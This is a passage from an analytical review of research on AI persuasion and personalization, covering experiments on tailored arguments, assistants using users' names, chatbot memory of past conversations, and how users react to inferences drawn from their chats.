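One Polish result suggests that personalization can matter. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the usual, personalized chatbot arguing for him raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the chatbot arguing for Nawrocki. Without personalization, this advantage disappeared. Personal appeals may do more to get people to act on their views than to change them. But the researchers found no similar effect among Nawrocki's supporters, and they tested so many outcomes that one or two such differences could easily be due to chance.

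### Experiments in which tailoring helped

Evidence from before these studies gave tailoring more support. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to write messages that matched people's personalities or politics. In one study, participants rated politicians' messages as more persuasive when the messages fitted their ideology, and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. The effect on donations was modest. For each standard deviation more liberal a participant was, they offered about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message.

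The strongest result in favour of tailoring comes from a more recent study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 900 American participants spent ten minutes debating online with either another participant or GPT-4, without being sure which. The questions included whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

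With the six facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Salvi and colleagues also report this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably better than a person. Human debaters gained nothing from the facts, possibly because they had only a few minutes to read them and work out how to use them.

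The headline figure compares tailored GPT-4 with human beings, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of tailoring. This comparison also favours tailoring, but with 150 debates in each group the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). For the ten topics on which people held the strongest opinions, even tailored GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was no longer significant.

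### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared tailored messages with. The donation study by Matz and colleagues compared a liberal message with a conservative one. Liberals could have preferred the liberal message because it attracted them or because the conservative one put them off. If the conservative one put them off, a good neutral message might work as well as the liberal one.

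Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used a tougher comparison. They had a language model write messages of about 200 words tailored to a particular reader, messages tailored to false attributes, and the most persuasive untargeted message it could produce. Tailoring to people's real demographic attributes did not make the messages more persuasive. This comparison is useful to a persuader deciding whether to collect personal data, because the realistic alternative to a tailored message is a good general one.

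The format of the debates may explain why six facts about its opponent helped GPT-4 so much. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't win by piling up evidence, and choosing the right point mattered more. They also assigned each participant a side at random, so what people typed was a poor guide to what they believed, and GPT-4 may have learned something from the facts that it couldn't learn from the debate. In the British experiments, by contrast, participants discussed their own opinions with a chatbot that could make 25 or more claims. These differences would make tailoring more useful in the debates, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

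Researchers have also tailored messages to very different characteristics. In a letter about the study by Hackenburg and Margetts, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that matching a message to someone's demographic group won't help if the person doesn't care much about belonging to it. They expected tailoring to personality or moral values to work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) largely agreed. They had tested one model with one kind of instruction, and described their result as a probable lower bound on how persuasive tailoring can be.

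That concession was fair in 2024, and the later British experiments only partly supersede it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models much richer information, including what each participant thought about the issue and why, and still found an effect of less than half a point. But they did not use personality or moral values, and none of these studies used two years of a participant's conversations about work, health and family.

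### Tailored arguments and personal cues

All these experiments tested whether personal information helps a model choose its arguments, but people who find assistants creepy are usually reacting to the display of personal knowledge. A tailored argument gives someone a reason that suits their circumstances or values, and they may never notice the tailoring. A personal cue, such as their name or a mention of their hobby, shows that the assistant knows about them, whether or not it supports an argument.

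One reply can contain both a personal cue and a tailored argument. "You mentioned in March that you'd lost your job" shows Nadia that the assistant remembers her, and also makes saving money more important. If the sentence persuaded her, we couldn't tell from the experiments described so far which part had done it. Hackenburg and Margetts told their model never to refer to the reader's personal details and not to make the tailoring obvious. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. They also found that having facts about the opponent made no meaningful difference to GPT-4's writing style, and suspect that it used the facts to choose which issues to raise. These experiments therefore tested tailored arguments with almost no personal cues.

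Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, did nearly the opposite, keeping the arguments the same and adding personal cues. Their 407 British participants read about a flood barrier planned in Harborview, a fictional city, so none of them had a prior opinion about the project. Experts had recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

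The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the assistant, all with the same counterarguments. Two versions used contextualization, which means framing a message in terms of the recipient's background. They gave a one-sentence answer, said they would explain it based on the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies and terms from that field. Two versions were superficially warm, with emojis and praise such as "Great question".

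| Assistant | Confidence in experts before | Confidence after | Fall | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, with background | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, no background | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, with background | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain assistant, which used neither warmth nor references to the participant's background, was the most persuasive. In the main analysis, background references alone reduced persuasion by about 7 points, as did warmth alone. The assistant that combined them was nearly as persuasive as the plain one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

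The evidence is too weak to conclude that personal cues make assistants less persuasive in general. The estimates are imprecise, and the 7-point losses could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. Averaged over warm and neutral assistants, references to people's background made no detectable difference. The two cues interacted in a surprising way, and a surprising interaction from a single experiment needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it.

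References to people's background also lengthened the answers, from roughly 98 words to 119, and both cues made the answers easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues took length and readability into account, the interaction between the two cues remained, but the separate losses from background references and from warmth were no longer significant. This doesn't prove that length or readability caused those losses, because both changed along with the cues. Extra length alone can't explain the whole pattern, because background references added the same number of words to the warm assistant's answers, where they did no apparent harm.

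Yazan and colleagues suggest several explanations that they did not test. Analogies to someone's hobby add nothing to the case against a flood budget, and irrelevant material tends to weaken relevant arguments. Praise and personal references may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over. Or personal details may have seemed odd in a cold reply, which would explain why they did better in a warm one. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they found the assistant creepy or manipulative, so the experiment can't show whether unease contributed to the result.

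The researchers did ask participants about trust, and neither personal cue detectably raised it. The argument that such cues manipulate people depends on the cues raising trust. But the participants had typed in their job and hobbies only a few minutes earlier, and the researchers had told them that the assistant would use these details. A reference to them therefore didn't suggest a long memory or any particular effort. A fact that a user mentioned months ago might have a different effect.

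Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant, siding with a program over a panel of experts. That share hardly varied between versions of the assistant, including the one with no personal touches. The cues that changed people's confidence in the experts made little difference to their decisions. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't capture small shifts in opinion and each group had only about 70 initial approvers. It also had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so some of the 57% may have changed their minds anyway.

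### What a small average can hide

An average effect of 0.43 points could mean that nearly everyone moved a little, or that one person in twenty moved by 8.6 points and the others did not move. The second possibility would be more worrying, especially if the one in twenty were lonely, anxious or in debt. The British experiments tailored arguments to opinions and demographics, and none tried to exploit a weakness. Researchers would be unlikely to get ethical approval to frighten anxious people into buying something, so experiments are least likely to cover the case that El-Sayed and colleagues worry about most.

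The experiments were also short, and a nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor model of two years with an assistant that has helped someone through a divorce. Influence could build up over that time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a second conversation might add to the remaining effect of the first. People could also grow used to an assistant and discount what it tells them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found that five days of repeated use did more than personalization to change how people saw an assistant.

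A tailoring effect too small for any user to notice could still matter to a company or a political party if it were repeated across a hundred million chats, particularly since an assistant that already stores personal information can easily tailor its replies. But a shift of one point in average agreement does not mean that one voter in a hundred has changed sides, and a referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* doubted that even two or three points on such a scale would meaningfully influence an election. Participants in that project also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and few people have long political arguments with chatbots in everyday life. Repetition across many chats would also multiply the effect of untailored argument, which is far larger than the effect of tailoring.

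A weak effect also leaves the moral question open, because Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, and an attempt can fail. A company that used people's names to win trust it knew it hadn't earned would be acting manipulatively even if the names had no effect.

Finally, the experimenters chose the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each participant a political issue at random, and Yazan and colleagues gave everyone the same flood barrier. This is the right way to measure how much tailoring improves an argument, but much of the value of personal information is in deciding whom to approach, about what, and when, which these experiments didn't test. A loan offer that reached Nadia the day before her rent was due might persuade her by its timing alone, without being tailored to her personality.

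## Evidence on using a person's name

In April 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed the assistant calling them by name, though they had never told it their names. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) collected reactions from social media. A developer who had been looking for a way to turn the habit off called it "insanely creepy", and another user wrote that it felt like "a weird invasion of privacy".

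Unlike her lost job, Nadia's name gives her no reason to take the advice, so any effect it has on her decision must come about in some other way. This makes names a useful cue to study.

### Where the names came from

Some of the names appeared in the model's visible reasoning. OpenAI had just released models, including o4-mini, that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and ChatGPT shows users some of this text. One person complained of lines like "Daniel is working through XYZ" when ChatGPT was doing the work. Another, quoted by the technology site Nerdschalk, asked whether putting a name in the model's thoughts would improve the answer or just cause more errors. The site also relayed reports from people who had switched personalization off, and noted that OpenAI had not explained the behaviour.

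The names probably came from account data. In Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, Johann Rehberger published what he found in the model's context. An entry for one test account noted that the user "hasn't indicated what they prefer to be called" and then gave the account name, Wunder Wuzzi. On his main account, the profile drawn from old conversations also listed his first name, so the model could have learned a name from either the account entry or the profile. Willison's profile included his account name too. An OpenAI help page confirms that ChatGPT takes the display name from the user's account settings, but it doesn't mention whether the model sees it.

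This could also explain the reports from people with personalization off. Rehberger found the account name in a list of technical details, such as the user's subscription, browser and screen size, none of which depend on remembering a conversation. ChatGPT may have sent the list to the model regardless of the memory settings, but Rehberger did not report testing this.

In *Stop using my personal name*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer described a more practical problem. The name on the customer's billing account, surname included, had begun to appear in chats, code and documents. The customer asked ChatGPT how to disable this, and the answer opened with "Great question" and the customer's name. It went on to explain that the name was part of how the workspace was set up. (Language models are unreliable guides to their own software, so this may have been invented.)

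Contextual integrity explains this complaint well. People give a billing name so that a company can charge them, but a document containing that name may be passed to colleagues or clients who have no reason to know it. McAndrew and Koehnke's idea of creepiness as uncertainty better explains complaints about a greeting that only the user sees, since people didn't know how the assistant had got their name or why it had started using it.

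### Too many names, then too few

*ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users complained in September 2026 about ChatGPT again opening nearly every response with their name. OpenAI told the model to use names less often, and after the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, people began to complain that it used their names too rarely. One user said ChatGPT hadn't used their name in six conversations, although it knew it. Someone in the Reddit group MyBoyfriendIsAI reported that the chatbot had switched to generic pet names, even though it still remembered the nickname it was supposed to use.

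In December, OpenAI's Justin Bleuel announced a fix that would have ChatGPT use names "naturally" again, and admitted that the company had "overcorrected".

These complaints support the design view up to a point. Many of the people who objected in September may not have minded the assistant knowing their name, only using it in every reply. But some people want their name used and others find it creepy, so no single frequency will suit everyone. The posts can't show how many people are in each group, because those who don't mind either way have no reason to post. They also don't show whether anyone trusted ChatGPT's advice more, or followed it more often, when it used their name.

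### Names in marketing emails

Marketers have been putting names in emails for much longer, and researchers have measured what happens. Three well-known studies seem to contradict one another.

In *Getting too personal* (2008), Tiffany Barnett White and colleagues ran two studies of how willing people were to click through from a marketing email. The participants were undergraduates, according to the University of Illinois' *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates*. Some emails used only a name and home town, while others mentioned details such as a taste in books or cooking. Highly personal emails provoked reactance when the company didn't explain how its offer fitted what it knew about the person, mainly among people who saw little use in the service. When the offer was valuable and the company explained the connection, the extra details neither helped nor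 hurt.

People had volunteered the personal data in these studies, so White was surprised that they still minded how companies used it. This is good evidence that willingly sharing a fact doesn't mean accepting every use of it. But the studies provide little evidence about the effect of using names, because even the least personal emails contained one.

*What's in a “Name”?*, by Sunil Wattal and colleagues, examined names separately, using records of more than 10 million emails that a website had sent to over 600,000 customers. Customers responded well when the company chose products to match their preferences and badly when it greeted them by name, according to Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012). The bad response was stronger among people who didn't know the company well. The product matching was also personalization, but those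 emails didn't draw attention to the data behind it.

Temple University's *Personalized junk email repels potential customers* (2012), which summarizes a *Daily Mail* article, reports that 95% of people respond negatively to their name. The study didn't ask customers how they felt, so this figure presumably comes from its statistical model, which estimated how different customers responded. It doesn't mean that 95% of customers complained or stopped buying.

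The customers who received a greeting may also have differed from those who did not. If the website tended to greet people who were already losing interest, for example, using names would look more harmful than it was. Wattal and colleagues adjusted for differences between customers, including some they couldn't observe directly, but this is less convincing than choosing at random who gets a greeting.

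*Personalization in Email Marketing* (Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta, 2018) reports randomized experiments that reached millions of people. The senders were an online test-preparation company, the South American marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University, according to Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*. The table gives the results of the main experiment, which added the recipient's name to the subject line.

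| What recipients did | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 9.05% | 10.80% |
| Became a sales lead | 0.39% | 0.51% |
| Unsubscribed | 1.2% | 1.0% |

For every 10,000 emails, the name brought in 175 more opens and 12 more sales leads, and 20 fewer people unsubscribed. Extra opens alone don't account for all of the extra leads. Without the name, about 4.3% of the people who opened the email became leads. At that rate, 175 more opens would produce seven or eight more leads, not 12. The rest could have come from people paying closer attention once they had opened the email, and Sahni and colleagues do conclude that a name makes people put more effort into the rest of the message. (The calculation is only suggestive, because the name may also have attracted a different kind of reader.)

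### Why the email studies disagree

Wattal's and Sahni's studies conflict with each other. White's study doesn't really conflict with either, since it compared amounts of personal detail and never removed the name.

Familiarity with the sender can't fully explain how people react to the use of their name. People may accept it from a company they know and dislike it from a stranger, but Sahni and colleagues found that names helped both when companies were trying to win new customers and when they were trying to keep old ones.

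The name's position in the email may matter more. A name in the subject line can attract attention in a crowded inbox. People usually see a greeting only after opening the email, so it can't affect whether they open it, and it may just look like a sales trick. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two positions using the same emails and customers.

The randomized experiments are the better evidence on the effects of using a name, and the drop in unsubscribing makes it unlikely that names put off almost everyone. Some recipients may still have disliked seeing their name, as long as using names stopped more people from unsubscribing than it caused to unsubscribe.

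Both results are hard to apply to AI assistants. A name may help a marketing email stand out in an inbox, but someone who has just asked ChatGPT a question is already waiting for the answer. People had also seen their names in marketing emails for years, whereas ChatGPT's users in 2025 did not expect it to use theirs.

The email evidence also gives little support to the argument that a name manipulates people by winning trust they have no reason to give. If a name works by making people read more carefully, it should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. Nadia might look harder at the price of the battery. Marketers would still be exploiting a reflex, because a name in the subject line gives no information about the product. But they would gain her attention rather than her trust, and she could still decide the offer was poor.

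### The AI doctor that remembered

A chatbot experiment suggests the opposite. *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recruited 295 people online in September 2020 to consult a "Dr. Alex" about Covid-19. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be told that Dr. Alex was a human, an AI, or a human with AI assistance. In fact, every version was a scripted chatbot.

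At the first visit, patients filled in a health form, answered eight questions about their symptoms and habits, and received advice modelled on an official American self-checker. About ten days later, 223 of them came back to a doctor of the same supposed kind. Half the versions of the second visit drew on the first one, and the others started again:

| Subject | Doctor who remembered | Doctor who did not |
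|---|---|---|
| Name | Welcomed the patient by name | Asked what the patient would like to be called |
| Heart disease | Recalled that the patient didn't have it and checked | Asked whether the patient had it |
| Hand-washing | Recalled the earlier answer and asked for an update | Asked how often the patient washed their hands |

Patients then rated how much the doctor had treated them as an individual, how much the conversation had intruded on their privacy, and whether they intended to follow the advice. Eleven people failed attention checks, which left 212.

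Patients found the AI doctor more intrusive when it remembered them, and were less inclined to follow its advice. The opposite was true of the human and AI-assisted doctors. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks an AI that recognizes what is unique about a person "comes across as intrusive", according to Penn State's *Patients may not take advice from AI doctors who know their names*. The paper suggests that patients may see such recognition as a pretence of caring.

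If patients do see it that way, the argument that warmth leads to trust fails at its first step, because the familiar touch doesn't persuade them that the assistant cares. But the researchers didn't ask patients why they reacted as they did, and the reaction is less certain than the press release implies. The test of whether remembering had different effects for different doctors gave p = 0.09 for both intrusiveness and willingness to follow the advice. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time, and researchers normally require less than 5%.

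The human doctor condition had a worse problem, because 54 of its 69 patients (78%) thought they had been talking to an AI. Every reply arrived after two seconds, too fast for a person to type a long message, and the advice at the second visit was much the same as at the first. The experiment was meant to compare reactions to a human and an AI, but most people in the "human" group were also reacting to what they thought was an AI.

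Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, grouping patients by what they believed the doctor was. The difference in willingness to follow advice was now statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference in intrusiveness was not (p = 0.29). A further analysis suggested that when a doctor they believed was human asked for everything again, patients found her more intrusive, which made them less willing to follow her advice. They apparently expected a human doctor to remember them.

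Comparing people by their beliefs makes it harder to identify cause, however, because the researchers assigned the doctors at random but not the beliefs. If a patient found Dr. Alex repetitive, that might have led them both to decide it was an AI and to be less inclined to take its advice. The belief would then be correlated with the reluctance without causing it.

In simple correlations across all the doctors in the paper, patients who felt more recognized as individuals were somewhat more willing to follow the advice (0.32) and found the doctor no more or less intrusive (0.01). Patients who found the doctor more intrusive were less willing to follow the advice (−0.35). Unease and stated intentions are not always linked in this way with personalization. Nobody checked whether the patients later washed their hands more often.

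The study didn't test the effect of using a name on its own, which isn't clear from the press release's headline. The remembering doctor used the patient's name, medical history and habits together, so any of the three could have caused the reaction. The forgetful doctor asked what to call the patient, so the experiment compared remembering a name with asking for it again, and had no version that left the name out.

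In a later study from the same university, patients liked it when an AI doctor remembered social details about them, if they also had control over their privacy. This is another reason not to treat the 2021 result as a general rule.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only whether a modern assistant uses a person's name. Earlier chatbot research tended to combine using people's names with other friendly behaviour. *In Private, Secure, Conversational FinBots We Trust* (2022), for example, had people read about one of two imaginary banking chatbots. XRO23 was a plain technical tool, while Emma would use customers' preferred names, respond to their feelings and make small talk. Anyone who trusted Emma more could have been responding to any of these behaviours, and no one talked to it.

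A proper test would be easy to build. The assistant would write its reply, and software would then add the name or leave it out, so the two versions would differ only in the name. One group would see no name, a second would see a name they had typed into the chat, and a third would see a name taken from their account. If only the third group felt uneasy, the source of the name would be the problem. The experiment should also vary how often the name appears, since the complaints of September 2026 were about repetition, and run for several weeks, since people may get used to being named.

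Such a study would need many more people than the AI-doctor study, which had about 35 for each combination of doctor and memory. Suppose half of users follow a piece of advice when it comes without their name. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% when the name is included, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group. For a rise to 52%, they would need about 9,800. Many university laboratories could not recruit that many people, but a company that runs a popular assistant easily could.

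Researchers should include some wrong advice and record what people choose, as well as how creepy or trustworthy they find the assistant. If seeing their name makes people read more carefully, as it seems to in emails, they should follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. If they follow both more often, the name is making them more trusting whether or not the advice is good, which is what people who suspect manipulation fear.

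## Evidence on recalling past conversations and drawing inferences

Unlike the user's name, a fact recalled from an earlier conversation can improve an answer. It also reminds the user that the assistant has kept what she told it, and the assistant's wording can make this more or less obvious.

### Quoting people back to themselves

Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, tested different ways for a chatbot to refer to past conversations. Once a week for three weeks, 169 participants, aged 22.7 on average, chatted with a scripted chatbot about flossing. From the second week, one version quoted what the person had written ("Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'"), another paraphrased it ("Last week you said that your teeth hurt"), and another mentioned the earlier discussion only in general terms.

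People found the chatbot more engaged and more intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased them. But they were no more eager to keep using it, and the length of their answers didn't differ between versions.

The researchers also asked six questions about privacy. People whom the chatbot quoted were more concerned that it was collecting too much personal information than people who got only general references (p = 0.02). Three other differences, all on questions about intrusion, were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. With six questions and three versions to compare on each, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The average answer to every privacy question was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so on the whole people didn't think the chatbot had invaded their privacy.

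The researchers recorded all participants' answers whichever version they used, so the concern, if real, was about how visible the storage was. Contextual integrity doesn't easily explain this, since the information went to the same recipient for the same purpose in every version.

In interviews with 15 of the participants, several said they were surprised. One thought "oh shit, they record everything" but then decided it hardly mattered for dental hygiene. Another found it "unnerving" when the chatbot quoted them, because they hadn't expected it to be so smart. But a third participant found quotation reassuring, because they thought a paraphrase would have meant the system was processing the message and not just storing it.

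Forgetting also had drawbacks. Some people with the version that made only general references simplified their sentences because they doubted it could understand them, and one felt that it didn't matter what they wrote. When the interviewers showed people all three versions, ten liked the paraphrase best, five preferred the quotation, and all 15 ranked the general references last.

One participant was embarrassed when the chatbot brought up how rarely they flossed, even though flossing is not a very sensitive subject. People might react more strongly if an assistant quoted their remarks about a divorce.

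### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, chose a more personal subject. In their trial, 992 people completed five daily chats of 15 to 20 minutes about relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries or preparing for a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots:

- The chatbot without personalization started afresh every day.
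- The chatbot with a memory received a summary of the previous days' conversations.
- The chatbot with a survey profile received a summary of a questionnaire about the person's life, including their personality, politics, hobbies and recent events such as a divorce or a lost job.

The researchers told both personalized chatbots to be subtle. If a user liked quiet places, for example, the chatbot should recommend the library as a quiet spot to study without mentioning that it knew this. The trial therefore tested something close to the version of Nadia's reply that takes her lost job into account but doesn't bring it up. People still noticed the personalization and rated both chatbots as clearly more personalized than the plain one.

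The table shows how far each personalized group differed from the group without personalization. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over five days | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Willingness to act on its advice, after day one | −0.34* | −0.39* |
| Creepiness, after day five | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Regret about sharing information, after day five | +0.08 | +0.14 |
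| Impossible suggestions accepted, after day five | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Sensible suggestions accepted, after day five | +0.48* | +0.28 |

The researchers measured closeness by asking people which of seven pictures best showed their relationship with the chatbot. Closeness rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups, and so did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. There was no sign that people felt closer to a chatbot that remembered their troubles. They should have if remembering what people confide makes an assistant seem to care, as the argument that personal cues manipulate people assumes. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

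Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The groups gave similar answers when asked how intimate their conversations had been, but a language model's count of the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts people shared about themselves rose faster over the five days in the memory group. The average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). This analysis was exploratory and, unlike the main results, not corrected for multiple tests.

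Still, it fits what *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports about users of AI companions (chatbots made for company and role-play). Some said they felt "heard" because their companion remembered earlier conversations, and that they ended up sharing more than they had intended. Memory could also increase disclosure without changing how people feel, since a chatbot that asks about yesterday's quarrel prompts them to talk about it.

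### Did memory make the chatbot less creepy?

Akbulut and colleagues report their result on creepiness in two ways that seem to conflict. In the text, they write that neither kind of personalization made a significant difference to how creepy the model seemed, but in a chart caption they write that memory "reduces perceptions of model creepiness".

Both come from the same estimate. The memory group rated the chatbot 0.19 points less creepy, with a standard error of 0.13. The chart's bars extend one standard error either way, so the bar for memory runs from about −0.32 to −0.06 in the original units. Because it stops short of zero, it looks like a real reduction. The usual 95% interval is about twice as wide, from −0.44 to 0.06, and includes the possibility of no effect (p = 0.15). Adjusting for how often people used AI outside the study lowered the p-value to 0.098, which is still not significant.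 The caption therefore overstates the result. The trial does show that memory, used discreetly, didn't make the chatbot much creepier.

The researchers asked about creepiness only once, after the fifth session, so the trial can't show whether people found the personalized chatbots creepy at first and then got used to them.

### Why people were less willing to take advice on the first day

After every session, people rated how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to act on it than the group without personalization, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be reactance, because a chatbot that seems to know you before you have become acquainted can come across as presumptuous.

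This explanation doesn't work for the memory group. On the first day there were no earlier conversations, so the chatbot had no information about its users. It differed from the plain chatbot only in its instructions, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Both personalized chatbots, unlike the plain one, were instructed to avoid generic answers and to match the user's tone and emotional intensity. A model that must avoid generic advice but has no information about the user might well give worse advice, though nobody has tested this.

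Willingness dropped almost as much in the memory group as in the survey group. If people were reacting to a chatbot that knew too much, it should have dropped only in the survey group, so the chatbot's instructions could account for nearly all of both drops. Testing this explanation would require a fourth group whose chatbot had the same instructions but a memory that stayed empty all week.

The same problem affects every simple comparison between the memory group and the plain one, since their instructions differed on all five days. Changes over the week better show the effect of memory itself, because the memories accumulated while the instructions stayed the same. On this test, memory had no detectable effect on willingness to take advice. The gap between the two groups narrowed slightly, from 0.34 points to about 0.26 on the fitted trend, but this could be chance. The survey group's gap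 narrowed faster, to about 0.19, which was just significant (p = 0.046). The rise in disclosure passes the same test, which makes it somewhat more credible.

The trial also measured what people did. After the last session, participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They believed they would earn $0.10 for each physically possible use, plus $2 if all their uses were possible. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, of which ten were sensible, such as resetting a router, and ten were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread.

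People in the memory group accepted, on average, about half a sensible suggestion more than people in the plain group, but not significantly more impossible ones. If memory had made them trust the AI blindly, they should have accepted more of both. However, this difference comes from another exploratory analysis, and what the AI remembered, such as family quarrels, was irrelevant to its suggestions about paperclips. A more informative study would test whether people accept bad advice about their relationships from a chatbot that remembers those relationships.

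### More friend than tool

A longer trial also found that memory had small effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and friendly for some people and cool and formal for others. They also randomly decided whether the model could draw on a person's earlier chats, and whether that person discussed personal matters or politics with it.

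People noticed the memory, rating how much the model seemed to remember at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to their chats and 33.0 when it didn't. Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or to their emotional and social health. But it did move their view of the AI about 3 points away from "tool" and towards "friend", and increased their impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points.

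Warmth mattered much more, moving people 14.5 points towards "friend". Even without access to earlier chats, the warm models seemed 13 points more personalized than the cool ones. Some of what people attribute to an assistant's knowledge of them may therefore come from its tone. A user who finds an assistant too familiar could turn memory off and notice little improvement.

Seeing an AI as a friend could make someone more inclined to follow its advice, but a 3-point shift is a weak reason to expect that. The effect might be larger among people who already confide in an assistant.

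### Getting used to being remembered

People may mind a chatbot's memory less once they are used to it. Some of the people Cox and colleagues interviewed said their concern faded after the first time the chatbot repeated something. In the DeepMind trial, the survey group's reluctance to take advice partly wore off, although the chatbot's instructions may have caused that reluctance.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues has the clearest evidence of habituation, but it concerns warmth. People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on the first day, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. They were losing interest in something they had enjoyed. The trial doesn't show whether people get over an initial dislike of being remembered, which would be a different process.

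In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) followed 19 people for two weeks as they used an emotional-support chatbot with memory. Participants rated its helpfulness at 4.94 out of 7 in the first week and 5.14 in the second. Nobody used a version without memory, so the improvement could have come from practice rather than memory. Several participants had learned how to talk to the chatbot, and one kept messages as short as possible while still giving the context. Another wrote less because the advice had become repetitive, so shorter messages can indicate either comfort or withdrawal.

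Researchers could test habituation properly by asking people to rate an assistant's creepiness every day and switching on its memory partway through, at a different time for each group. If ratings jumped when the memory was switched on and then fell back, people would be getting used to it.

All these studies paid people to keep talking, so someone who found the chatbot unsettling had a reason to stay that an ordinary user wouldn't have. In the DeepMind trial, about 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end, and the rate was similar in all three groups. This is a reassuring sign, because if memory had seriously bothered people, more of the memory group should have left.

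The trials' short duration is a harder problem. The chatbot recalled information that was at most a few weeks old, usually in a conversation on the same general subject. Nadia's assistant repeated a remark months later, in a conversation about a different part of her life. Five days of relationship advice can't reproduce that, so the trials probably provide little evidence about the kind of recall that people find most jarring.

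### When the assistant draws its own conclusions

DeepMind's chatbots also had instructions not to speculate about their users. To find out how people feel about inferences, Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States load their own chat histories into the researchers' software. Each participant then rated about a dozen of the conclusions the software drew. The participants had picked half of these conclusions because they stood out, and the software had picked the other half because it scored them as the most sensitive.

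Even with this bias towards sensitive material, people were mostly comfortable. Their average comfort across all 215 inferences was 4.0 out of 5. Afterwards they described themselves as interested (4.33 out of 5) much more than upset (1.67), and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising:

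| How people rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The other 98 inferences had different combinations of ratings. In a statistical model that included both intrusiveness and surprise, each was linked to lower comfort.

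When an inference was intrusive but not surprising, people objected to the system having that information, but when it was also surprising, they wanted to know how the system could have worked it out. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to make it from her chats. Of the 18 participants, 15 raised this sort of concern, and some also wondered what else the system could infer and how long it would keep that information.

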